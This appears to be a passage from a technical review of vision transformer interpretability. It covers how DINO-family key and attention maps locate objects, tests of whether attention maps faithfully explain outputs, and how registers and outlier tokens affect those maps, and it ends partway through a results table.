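Such a pattern can hide an object even when the keys still identify it. Suppose each key has two numbers, one for content (1 for dog, −1 for grass) and one for position (3 on the left, −3 on the right). A dog patch on the left, (1, 3), has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a grass patch on the left, (−1, 3), but only −0.8 with a dog patch on the right, (1, −3). TokenCut would therefore split the photograph into left and right halves. If we divide the position numbers by six and keep the content numbers the same,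 the two similarities become −0.6 and 0.6, and TokenCut would separate the dog from the grass.

The real failures look much like this. When TokenCut used the newer models' unmodified keys, it missed the object in 34–58% of VOC 2007 photographs by returning a box that ran along two borders and covered at least 40% of the image.

Lin and colleagues multiplied the keys' components in the pareidolic subspace by a constant between 0 and 4. In both DINOv2-B and DINOv3-B, values below 1 steadily improved object discovery and values above 1 made it worse. They then developed a calibration that automatically shrinks each direction in the subspace until it varies on noise only as much as a typical direction outside it. The calibration needs one noise image and no labels. It raised DINOv3-B's CorLoc from 42.5 to 68.1, almost matching DINO-B's 68.7, and DINOv2-B's from 47.7 to 65.4. Across the small,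 base and large models, the share of photographs with the half-image failure fell to 3–17%.

The gain depends on choosing the right directions. Shrinking the same number of random directions left DINOv3-B at 42.6 and lowered DINOv2-B to 39.9. Removing the directions that vary most on natural photographs lowered the score in four of the six models, presumably because some of those directions encode image content.

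A failed segmentation therefore doesn't show that information about objects is missing. The calibration adds no information about the photograph, so what TokenCut used afterwards must already have been in the keys. This also explains how the newer models can do so well with trained read-outs. On ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling every pixel by class, a linear layer on DINOv3-B's features scored 51.7 mIoU with or without the calibration. Unlike cosine similarity, a trained layer can adjust how much weight it gives each direction.

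Other methods have recovered hidden objects. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), adding register tokens, which belong to no patch, raised DINOv2's CorLoc from 35.3 to 55.4, measured with a procedure similar to TokenCut. *Spec²R* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 30 points on VOC 2007 for three supervised models, although none of them outperformed DINO.

In DINOv3, a single attention head can be enough to locate objects. Seven of DINOv3-B's twelve last-layer heads have much less of the fixed pattern in their keys than the other five. Lin and colleagues picked the head with the least and ran TokenCut on its keys alone, which gave 71.5 CorLoc on a held-out set of photographs, compared with 67.8 for all heads after calibration. Choosing the head this way requires no hand-drawn masks, unlike the best-head rule in some attention-map scores. The approach failed for DINOv2, where the pattern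 is spread over every head.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern alone could cause the failure. As they added more of DINOv3-B's template to DINO-B's keys, DINO-B's object discovery score fell. When the template accounted for about the same share of the variance as in DINOv3-B, the score dropped to DINOv3-B's level.

They then shuffled the template's values among the patches, which destroyed its smooth spatial pattern but kept its directions and its share of the variance. The shuffled version did just as much damage. The waves and gradients make the subspace easy to find, but the damage comes from its share of the variance.

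These experiments all change the keys that TokenCut receives, not the keys the model uses to compute attention. They support the claim that object information is present in DINOv2 and DINOv3, but they don't test whether either model uses it. The pattern that interferes with TokenCut may be useful to the model, for example by helping each patch find its neighbours.

### How the training objective matters

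DINO's loss applies only to the [CLS] output. iBOT, a later method, keeps this image-level loss and adds a patch-level one, which trains the student to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use both kinds of loss.

Lin and colleagues calculated the pareidolia index at every layer and found it high in the early and middle layers of all four methods. In DINO it fell over the last few layers to 0.22, but in iBOT it was still 0.68 in the last layer. They found a similar split among 24 models from 11 families, where the four models with only an image-level loss had last-layer values from 0.08 to 0.24 and the twenty with a patch-level loss had values from 0.48 to 0.96.

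Published models differ in many ways besides their loss, so Lin and colleagues also trained two small ViTs from scratch on the same 100 ImageNet classes, with the same data order, schedule and random seed. Only one model had the patch-level loss. A clear gap in the index appeared within ten epochs and never closed. At the end of training, the model with the patch-level loss scored 5.6 CorLoc points lower, although its nearest-neighbour classification accuracy was higher (69.7% against 66.3%).

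In a second comparison, they continued training a published iBOT model for 20,000 steps, once with its full loss and once without the patch-level part. Removing that part lowered the index and raised the final CorLoc score by 8.4 points relative to the model trained with the full loss. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that a patch-level loss helps keep the pattern strong in the last layer and makes object discovery worse. But DINOv3-B trails DINO-B by 26 points, so other differences may also contribute.

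One possible explanation is Gram anchoring, a part of DINOv3's training that keeps the similarities between patches stable. Cuttano and colleagues suggest that it may strengthen positional signals as a side effect. The smaller DINOv3 models were not trained with it directly, but they learned to reproduce the outputs of the seven-billion-parameter model, which was.

The reason a patch-level loss has this effect is less certain. Lin and colleagues propose that predicting hidden patches teaches a model strong expectations about what each patch should contain, and that these expectations become visible when the image offers no evidence. They compare this to human pareidolia, but their experiments vary the loss and do not test for the expectations themselves. A simpler possibility is that predicting a hidden patch from nearby patches requires its position, so the model keeps positional information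 in its keys.

### Segmentation pictures as a diagnostic tool

Work by Yu, Franzen and colleagues is relevant to that second possibility, and they also argue for using segmentation pictures to understand models. They sort patches from many photographs into 27 clusters and colour each photograph by cluster. If the clusters follow content, dogs should have the same colour wherever they appear. If they follow position, the same corner will have the same colour across photographs.

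The researchers applied the protocol to every layer of eight self-supervised models and two supervised ones, and made separate pictures of the keys, queries, values and full patch tokens. Keys from models trained on hidden patches showed strong position effects. In MAE, for instance, the bottom-left corner of every example fell into the same cluster. DINO's keys showed the effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and DINOv3's showed it throughout the network. Full patch tokens were usually much less affected, but DINOv3-Large grouped the top and bottom of many photographs as "ceiling" and "floor" regardless of their content.

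They support the pictures by measuring the normalised mutual information between a pixel's location and its cluster, which is zero when location doesn't help predict the cluster. They calculate the same number for the human labels to distinguish a model's positional bias from the typical layout of real scenes, with sky at the top and ground at the bottom.

Yu, Franzen and colleagues argue that such pictures make differences between models clear to non-specialists. Their example is the belief that a ViT's keys generally carry strong information about objects. That belief came largely from studies of DINO, and the pictures show at a glance that it doesn't carry over to models trained on hidden patches. Segmentation led to a real gain in understanding here. The protocol is informative because it compares many images, layers and models by a fixed procedure, so a bias that a single attractive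 map could hide shows up as a repeated error.

The protocol's scores still depend on details of the read-out. Applying or omitting the model's final normalisation step, which rescales each token's numbers, changes the scores of DINOv3-Base and DINOv3-Large by more than 15 mIoU points each, while no other model in the comparison changes by more than about 6. Across models and layers, stronger position effects went with lower segmentation scores (a correlation of −0.59), but the pictures don't establish what causes what. Some of the correlation follows from the definitions, as the researchers point out, because any position effect beyond that of the human labels is itself a segmentation error.

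They go further and argue that positional information in keys and queries causes these models to attend to nearby patches. The two measures are positively correlated (0.70), and attention scores are computed from keys and queries, so the cause must lie somewhere in those vectors. But neighbouring patches often look alike, so the models could also attend to them because their content is similar. Removing only the positional component inside the network, then checking whether attention still favours nearby patches, would help separate the two explanations.

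## Do attention maps pass tests of faithfulness?

To find out whether a model's output depends on what its attention map highlights, researchers have to change the attention weights or the input and see whether the output changes. A dispute over such experiments began in language processing in 2019, and vision researchers have since adopted many of the tests used in it.

### The dispute in language processing

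In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested networks that mostly read a text word by word and then use one attention step to weigh the words' vectors. They argued that if the attention weights explain an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different answer.

Their first experiment compared the weights with two such measures, the gradient of the output for each word and the change in the output after deleting the word, and often found weak agreement. In the second experiment, they kept the trained network fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output nearly unchanged. They often found such weights. For a film review, the original weights might favour "dreadful" and the substitutes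 might favour "was", without changing the network's verdict. This can happen because the network has already mixed each word's vector with those of its neighbours. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how reliable transformers are, concludes that the result undermines raw attention as a causal explanation.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the substitute weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network learns its attention together with its other parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to make the same predictions with different attention. This was harder, and how far the weights could diverge depended on the dataset. When they gave every word equal weight instead, the model did about as well as before on some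 datasets, so attention couldn't explain much there. They also passed the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. It did better with those weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither claims that attention weights are automatically faithful or that they give the only possible explanation of an answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be one explanation among several, and that researchers have to check whether it is for each model and task. Checking matters more in a ViT because it has many attention steps instead of one, and residual connections carry information past each of them.

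### Testing a map against the output

Suppose a photograph has four patches: a dog's head, its body, grass and sky. A classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Removing the grass lowers this by 0.6, removing the head lowers it by 0.2, and removing the body or the sky has no effect. The effects add up, so removing all four patches lowers the probability to 0.1. One map ranks the patches head, body, grass, sky, and another ranks them grass, head, body, sky.

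A deletion test removes patches in the order the map ranks them, most important first. With the dog map, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. With the grass map, it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, then to 0.1, where it stays. Researchers usually report the area under the curve of these probabilities, but a plain average is enough here. A low value is good, because removing the patches that matter most should lower the probability early. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds patches in the same order, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how far the model's confidence falls when it receives only the top-ranked patches, here the top two.

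| Score | Better if | Dog map | Grass map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (average probability) | Low | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Insertion (average probability) | High | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency (confidence lost) | Low | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| IoU of the top two patches with the dog | High | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The grass map does better on every test that involves the classifier's output but worse on IoU. Any localisation score can mislead in this way, because it compares the map with the object without using the classifier's output.

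Real classifiers sometimes behave like this one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removed one patch token at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. It divided the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it. For photographs of ping-pong balls, this ratio averaged 3.35 in a supervised ViT and 4.83 in one pretrained with DINO. The ball is often tiny, and the models seem to recognise the surrounding scene instead. In some other photographs, the most influential tokens covered a watermark. These cases are not typical, since the ratio averaged only 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO across the 26,317 photographs that all the tested models classified correctly.

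Another test is whether explanation maps depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back, to see whether its explanation maps changed. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map even when the network was largely random.

Raw attention passes only part of this check. Randomising the whole network changes the map, as the untrained ViT's low mask score in the DINO experiments showed. But randomising only the final classifier makes the output meaningless and leaves the map unchanged, because the model computes its attention before that step. For the same reason, a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same [CLS] map whether we are explaining why the model answered "cat" or why it gave some probability to "dog".

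### How the methods compare

Several methods try to improve on the raw map. Attention rollout follows the weights through all the layers. If A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, rollout computes

$$R_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I)\,R_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

and takes the [CLS] row of the final matrix as the map. Adding I allows for the residual connection. Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the class.

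Gradient-weighted attention makes the map depend on the class by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. Relevance methods start from the class score and work backward through the layers, dividing it among the inputs of each step until every patch has a share. AttnLRP is a recent example with special rules for attention. Grad-CAM, which comes from work on convolutional networks, uses the features of the patch tokens instead of attention weights. It multiplies each feature by its average gradient and adds up the results.

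Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested ten methods on three supervised ViTs. They found that the usual deletion scores sometimes ranked a random map above established methods, so they devised another score, SaCo. It sorts the pixels into ten groups by importance and replaces one group at a time with the image's average value. Let s_i be the total importance of group i, with the most important group first, and d_i the fall in confidence when that group is missing. Then

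$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|}$$

where σ_ij is 1 if d_i is at least as large as d_j, and −1 otherwise. The score is 1 if every pair of groups is in the right order, and it averages 0 for a random map.

The largest recent comparison is *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026), which ran 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven kinds of vision transformer, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. One of its localisation scores, the pointing game, counts how often a map's highest value falls inside the object's bounding box. The table lists the paper's results for the standard ViT-B/16 next to the SaCo scores.

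| Method | SaCo | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 0 | 0.61 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.18 | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 0.46 | – |
| Transformer Attribution (relevance) | 0.39 | – |
| AttnLRP (relevance) | – | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.93 |

According to SaCo, raw attention contains only a little information about which pixels matter. Adding gradients improves the score more than adding layers does, and using them in the last layer alone raises it from 0.18 to 0.38. Scores also depend on the number of groups: raw attention scores 0.32 with five groups and 0.14 with twenty.

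A method can evidently locate the object well but do poorly at identifying what the model used. Grad-CAM has the best localisation in the table and the lowest SaCo score of any real method. Some of this contrast may arise because the tests used different models and perhaps different versions of Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's stability score on ViT-B/16 changed from 1.94 to 0.27 between two implementations. But *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) also found that rollout beat Grad-CAM on deletion (0.345 against 0.414) and insertion (0.848 against 0.820) for a ViT that classified photographs of Mexican buildings.

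The pointing game is also easy to do well on. The bounding boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so rollout's score of 0.64 is barely better than choosing points at random. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of a map's total weight that falls inside the object's exact outline. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM put 56% of its weight there, compared with 18% for a random map. On three other transformers, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game and put between 51% and 60% of its weight inside the outline.

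The benchmark is inconclusive on faithfulness. Its main test removes random sets of input values and correlates the drop in the output with the importance the map assigned to those values. The correlations fell between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method on every model, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Rollout was the most stable method when the input changed slightly, but this is weak evidence in its favor because its maps are nearly flat, and a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. Rollout and AttnLRP also worked on only one of the eight models, since the others lack a [CLS] token or use forms of attention that these methods don't cover.

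Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't mark a region that counts against the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the item with the highest weight and checked whether the model's confidence fell. On a benchmark of questions about photographs, confidence rose instead in 40% of cases, but in only 6% when they multiplied the weights by their gradients. They tested question-answering models rather than plain ViTs, but attention weights can't be negative in either.

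### Do deletion tests use unnatural images?

A well-known weakness of deletion tests is that a photograph with blanked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because useful information is missing. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, removing 30% of the pixels lowered confidence by more than 0.9, even when a random map determined the order of removal.

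Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, can process an image with patches missing, because they accept any number of tokens. Kang and colleagues therefore left out one token at a time instead of painting over its patch. With 195 of 196 tokens still in place, the input remains close to normal. But removing single tokens misses redundancy. If either of two patches is enough to identify a dog, removing only one changes nothing, and both appear unimportant.

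Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another answer in 2019, retraining the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained model is a different model and may rely on other features. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing an item, including setting the attention it receives to zero.

Ayyar and colleagues used a score that compares deleting the most important parts of an image first with deleting the least important parts first. Both orders create strange images, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the ranking. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a random map scored 0.02 and AttnLRP scored 8.69. A fixed blob in the centre of the image scored 1.26 without using the model, because the subject is often there.

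The same experiment gives the best evidence in favour of attention. Ayyar and colleagues modified rollout to keep the heads separate and discard all but their highest values. This version scored 8.05, close to AttnLRP, although it used neither gradients nor the class. So attention weights can rank patches well by their effect on the output if they are suitably processed. The test was on a supervised classifier, and it doesn't show that a raw map from a single layer would do as well.

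### Self-supervised models have no class to explain

All of these scores depend on a class probability or an answer, but DINO in its usual form outputs only vectors. Nishankar and colleagues left self-supervised models such as DINOv2 and MAE for future work. Kang and colleagues could include DINO because they tested it as an ImageNet classifier. Their results suggest that this classifier relies on the object more than the supervised one does, which fits DINO's object-like maps. But they didn't compare the influential tokens with the attention maps, and their result applies to DINO together with a classifier rather than DINO alone.

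A test of the self-supervised model itself can use the final [CLS] vector as its target. Let z(x) be the vector for photograph x, and x_S the same photograph without the patches in a set S. A deletion curve can then plot

$$\cos\big(z(x),\,z(x_S)\big)$$

which starts at 1 and falls as the vector turns away from its original direction. For sufficiency, researchers would keep only the highlighted patches and see how close the cosine stays to 1. Gradient methods need some other target, because the cosine of a vector with itself is already at its maximum, where the gradient is zero.

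This target also changes what a faithful map should look like. The [CLS] vector may well encode the grass along with the dog. If so, a map that outlines only the dog is incomplete, even if it segments the dog perfectly.

An attention map might also be meant to explain why two photographs are similar. A photograph of a dog in a meadow is probably similar to one of the same breed on a beach because of the dog, and to one of a cow in a meadow because of the grass. A faithful explanation would have to differ between the two comparisons, but the dog photograph's [CLS] map is the same in both. At most, the map can describe what went into the photograph's vector, not which part of that vector makes two images similar.

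Researchers could also keep DINO's projection head and explain the probability of one of its 65,536 categories. All the methods for classifiers would then apply. But nobody defined the categories, so it would often be unclear what the map explained.

### Training the maps to look focused

Two papers from 2026 try to make the maps more focused. Nozawa and colleagues change the training objective. For each photograph, their algorithm draws a random box, finds the last-layer heads with the most attention inside it and switches off the others. It then trains the student's output to match the teacher's output for a crop of that box. A second loss uses the heads that attend outside the box, and the teacher receives the photograph with the box masked.

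The boxes are random, so the training never specifies an object's outline, but it does train each head's map to correspond to what the head contributes to the output. Higher segmentation scores don't test that correspondence, but one of the paper's retrieval experiments does. The task was to find photographs containing a particular object, given a query photograph that might show several. Using only the heads whose maps covered the object raised precision on the COCO dataset from 54.2% to 55.2% with ordinary DINOv2, and from 52.7% to 55.9% with the model trained with the new losses. The gain from choosing heads by their maps thus grew from 1.0 to 3.2 points, and by a similar amount on a second dataset. This is modest evidence that the maps became more faithful, because retrieval precision depends on the model's output and not on how the maps look.

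van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, change the attention formula instead and add no loss for focus. Alongside the usual softmax weights, their model computes a second set that is largest where the match between query and key is worst. It subtracts a multiple α of the second set from the first, replaces negative results with almost zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. With α = 0.5, for example, softmax weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.84, 0.16 and practically 0. The model learns α during training.

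They drew the maps with a relevance method and measured what share of the highlighted weight fell on the object. When they counted only the strongest values, the share was over 25 percentage points higher than in an ordinary ViT. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 79.0%.

They also tested whether the models relied less on the background. The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and most birds in the training set appear on the matching background. Accuracy on the hardest group, waterbirds on land, rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. When van der Wal and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in a separate object detection test, the detector built on the ordinary ViT lost 0.7 points of precision, while the new version's precision did not drop. These results, which don't rely on attention maps, support the claim that the new model depends less on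 the background.

The change in behaviour is small compared with the change in the maps, although the two are measured in different units. If the old maps had correctly shown a heavy reliance on the background, the effect on behaviour would probably have been larger. Van der Wal and colleagues show photographs that the ordinary ViT classified correctly and confidently with its attention on the background, and they take these as signs of shortcuts. Misleading maps could also explain these cases, since large ViTs can store information about the whole image in background tokens.

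A clean outline is weaker evidence about how a model works when the training method or attention formula favours focused maps than it was in DINO, where it was unexpected. It still shows that information about the object's location is present, but it doesn't rule out reliance on the background, because the tokens covering a dog, for example, may already contain information about the grass around it.

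## Do the cleaner maps of large models show where their output comes from?

The attention maps of large ViTs such as DINOv2 often have a few very bright spots on empty background. Training the model with extra register tokens removes the spots, and the maps then look much more like DINO's. But the last attention step of the largest DINOv2 models draws mainly on the registers, which the maps leave out, as Lappe and Giese (2025) found in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*.

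### Bright spots on the background

*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, traces the spots to unusual patch tokens. In the 40-layer giant DINOv2 model, most final patch vectors have a length (norm) below 100, but 2.37% are longer than 150. These outliers usually belong to patches that look like their neighbours, such as part of a clear sky. They emerge around layer 15, and only after about a third of training. Of the six model sizes tested, only the three largest have them.

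Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens. The probes identified an outlier's position in the image 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for an ordinary token, and reconstructed its pixels less accurately. But they recognised the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from an outlier, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token and 87.3% from the [CLS] token. The outliers therefore contain less local information than ordinary tokens and more information about the whole image. The researchers concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches as storage. If so, a bright spot on the sky doesn't mean that the sky mattered, because the token there no longer describes that part of the image.

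Registers give the model somewhere else to store this information. They are learned vectors that the model adds to the sequence before the first layer, uses in every attention step and discards at the end. With four registers, DINOv2's very long vectors appeared only in the registers and not among the patches. Classification accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Darcet and colleagues wrote that registers "enable interpretable attention maps in all vision transformers".

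Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that registers can also be added to a finished model without retraining. They found that a few neurons in the small networks that follow the attention steps create the outliers. In the large DINOv2, fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17 have exceptionally high values on outlier patches. For each of these neurons, they copied the highest value to an extra token and set the neuron's value to zero in all other tokens. The outlier then formed in the extra token, the spots disappeared from the map, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

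The same edit can move the outliers to any chosen patches, and the researchers arranged them in the shape of a heart. The [CLS] token's attention follows the outliers, so a peak in the map can mark a place where the model stores information that has little to do with the image at that point. The stored information still matters to the model. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without giving the outliers a new location, the classification accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell by about 20%.

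### Which models have outliers, and why

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. It found outliers in small supervised models and in the base-size OpenCLIP, but none in DINO or the base-size DINOv2, so size alone doesn't explain them. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach et al., 2025) also found outliers in a small supervised model, and adding registers only partly removed them.

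The storage explanation doesn't extend to every architecture. In one model of PVT, a transformer that shrinks its patch grid from stage to stage, a probe could read the position of every outlier token perfectly, and the outliers were worse than ordinary tokens for classification (63.5% against 69.3%). This is the opposite of the pattern in DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues show which models have outliers, but they could test registers only in DINOv2 because they had no pretrained versions of the other models with registers, so it remains unclear which of those models would benefit from them.

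They also report that the large DINOv2 has bright spots in its attention maps but no matching long vectors in its output, and conclude that the two phenomena are distinct. The choice of layer may explain the mismatch. They measured the vectors after the last layer, and according to Jiang and colleagues, the longest vectors in this model shrink in that layer. The long vectors may well have been there one layer earlier, when the [CLS] token attended to them.

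Baxevanakis and colleagues did not explain what caused the outliers. Later in the year, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) partly explained it for the large DINOv2 in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*. They tracked background patches that received more final attention than any part of the object. These patches first attended strongly to the [CLS] token, with an average weight of 0.40 at layer 15. Their vectors grew sharply from about layer 17, and the [CLS] token began to attend heavily to them around layers 18 to 20.

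Ma and colleagues then blocked all patches from attending to [CLS]. The average length of the affected vectors fell from 523 to 124, and their share of the [CLS] token's final attention fell from 0.29 to 0.12. A bright background patch therefore probably passes back to [CLS] some information that it copied from [CLS] a few layers earlier. Other causes must also contribute to the length of these vectors, because 124 is still more than twice the length of an ordinary patch's vector.

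### Splitting the output into two sums

People who read an attention map as an explanation usually rely on what Lappe and Giese call the patch integration assumption. It holds that the model's vector for the whole image is a weighted sum of the last layer's patch features, and that the map shows the weights. In a model with registers, the last attention step gives the [CLS] token

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{patches}}a_i v_i\;+\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{registers}}a_j v_j$$

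where each a is an attention weight and each v is a token's value vector. The formula leaves out the [CLS] token's attention to itself and the residual connection.

Suppose a photograph has four patches, two of a dog, one of grass and one of sky. The [CLS] token gives them weights of 0.10, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01, and gives the remaining 0.8 to the registers. A heat map of the patches leaves out the registers, so it shows only a fifth of the attention, but a viewer can't tell this from the picture because its colours are scaled to the brightest patch. The dog stands out clearly against a dark background, and a mask of the patches that hold 60% of the patch attention would match it exactly, with an IoU of 1.

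The effect on the output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose the dog patches have the value (1, 0), the other two patches (0, 0) and the registers (0, 1). The patch sum is then (0.18, 0) and the register sum is (0, 0.8), so the output is (0.18, 0.8). Its cosine similarity is 0.98 with the register sum and only 0.22 with the patch sum. But if the registers' value were (1, 0), the patch sum would point in the same direction as the output, with the same attention weights. The registers' share of the attention alone therefore doesn't show that the map is misleading.

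### Restricting attention to one kind of token

Lappe and Giese measured attention and its effect on the output in the four published DINOv2 models with registers: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). On photographs from the COCO dataset, the last layer's [CLS] token attended mainly to patches in the small and base models and gave more weight to registers in the large and giant ones. In the giant model, [CLS] attended mostly to patches for some photographs and nearly ignored them for others.

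They then computed the last attention step three times for each photograph: once normally, once with all attention to the registers set to zero, and once with all attention to the patches set to zero. To compare the results, they used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors arrange the same images in the same way. Let X be a matrix with one row per image, containing the normal outputs, and Y the matching matrix of patch-only outputs. After subtracting each column's average,

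$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product for every pair of images, so it shows which images the model represents similarly. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such matrices. It equals 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal.

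For example, four photographs could show a dog on grass, a dog on sand, a cow on grass and a cow on sand. Suppose the patch sum contains one number for the animal (1 for dog, −1 for cow), and the register sum contains one number for the ground (1 for grass, −1 for sand). The patch sums group the photographs by animal and the register sums group them by ground, so the CKA between them is 0. The full output contains both numbers and has a CKA of 0.71 with each sum. A map over the patches could then help explain why the outputs for the two dog photographs are similar, but not why the outputs for the two grass photographs are.

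In the small and base models, the CKA between the patch-only and normal outputs was close to 1. In the large and giant models, the two outputs diverged strongly, and the giant model's normal output was closer to the register-only version than to the patch-only one. The pattern was the same for ImageNet photographs. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on normal outputs, using one example from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on patch-only outputs of new photographs. It performed poorly for the large and giant models, so their patch sums lacked class information in the form the classifier had learned to use.

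One example from the giant model with registers has a clean attention map, but the cosine similarity between its patch sum and the full output is −0.0092, which means the two vectors are almost exactly perpendicular. Lappe and Giese note that the gap is not this extreme for every image, and they don't report an average.

This single cosine is also weaker evidence than the CKA results. If the registers added the same large vector to every photograph, each output would point in a different direction from its patch sum, but the differences between photographs would stay the same. CKA subtracts the averages first, so a constant vector cannot lower it. Adding varying amounts of that vector could lower it, though, and the registers' share of attention varies widely in the giant model. So it matters whether the registers' content differs between images.

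### Do the registers contain anything about the image?

The giant model's registers have almost identical cosine similarity scores for every image. In the register with the longest vector, the average similarity between two photographs is 0.9989. Lappe and Giese found that a few enormous numbers dominate the comparison. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first number it would be 0. Before the attention step, the model applies a normalisation that shrinks these large numbers, and the key and value matrices can then filter them out.

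Probes confirm that registers contain image-specific information. Jiang and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs with 83.1% accuracy from a trained register of the large DINOv2. But registers preserve little of an image's layout. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a network to rebuild photographs from four registers alone, and it recovered some of the colour and texture but lost much of the detail about objects and their positions. A register also has no location, so a heat map over the patches cannot display its contribution. Tracing that contribution would require following the register back through the earlier layers where it attended to patches.

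These results show that the registers contain image-specific information, but not that the output depends on it. A more direct test is to exchange registers between photographs. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) did this with small and base models of DINOv2 and DINOv3 in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. Setting the registers to zero after every layer cut the small DINOv3's classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. But when they replaced the registers with ones from other photographs, average registers or matched random noise, accuracy stayed within about one point of the original. Performance on segmentation and on matching points between images also barely changed.

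The smaller models evidently need ordinary-looking registers, but these don't have to come from the same photograph. This agrees with Lappe and Giese's finding that the patches determine the output in models of these sizes. Parodi and colleagues didn't test the large and giant models, where swapping registers between photographs would show whether the output depends on the information the registers hold about each image.

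### The residual connection has a similar effect

Removing the registers does not restore the patch integration assumption in the largest models. In a model without registers, the [CLS] token after the last attention step is

$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{patches}}a_i v_i\;+\;a_{\mathrm{CLS}}v_{\mathrm{CLS}}\;+\;o_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{\mathrm{prev}}$$

The last term is the previous layer's [CLS] vector, which the residual connection adds unchanged. It has no attention weight, so no map shows it, however large it is.

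Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch sum and the residual term in the original DINOv2 models. Both contributed in the three smaller models, but the residual term was much longer in the giant model. They also compared the [CLS] vector at each layer with its final version. It changed sharply at the last layer in the three smaller models, but in the giant model it approached its final form gradually and was already very similar one layer before the end. The last layer's attention therefore made only a small correction in the giant model, and that layer's map can explain at most this correction.

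A vector's length is only a rough measure of its influence, since a few very large values can dominate the length, as they do in the registers. But the CKA test again showed that patch-only outputs no longer represented the full output well in the larger models. Lappe and Giese suggest that these models have enough capacity to finish summarising the image before the last layer. They recommend building future models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the earlier layers, although they didn't train such a model or measure any loss of accuracy.

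The tests cover only the last layer and one family of models. The result applies directly to most published attention maps, but a map from an earlier layer might describe that layer's contribution better. DINO's well-known maps come from small and base-size models, and DINOv2 models of those sizes pass the test when they have registers, so the giant model's failure doesn't show that DINO's maps fail too.

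### Better masks from less representative maps

Researchers often judge cleaner maps by how well they segment objects. Jiang et al. and Ma et al. both averaged the last layer's [CLS] maps over all heads, turned them into masks and compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines for the same 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the mean IoU as a percentage. "Added register" means a register added without retraining.

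| DINOv2 model | Measured by | No registers | Trained registers | Added register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Jiang and colleagues | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
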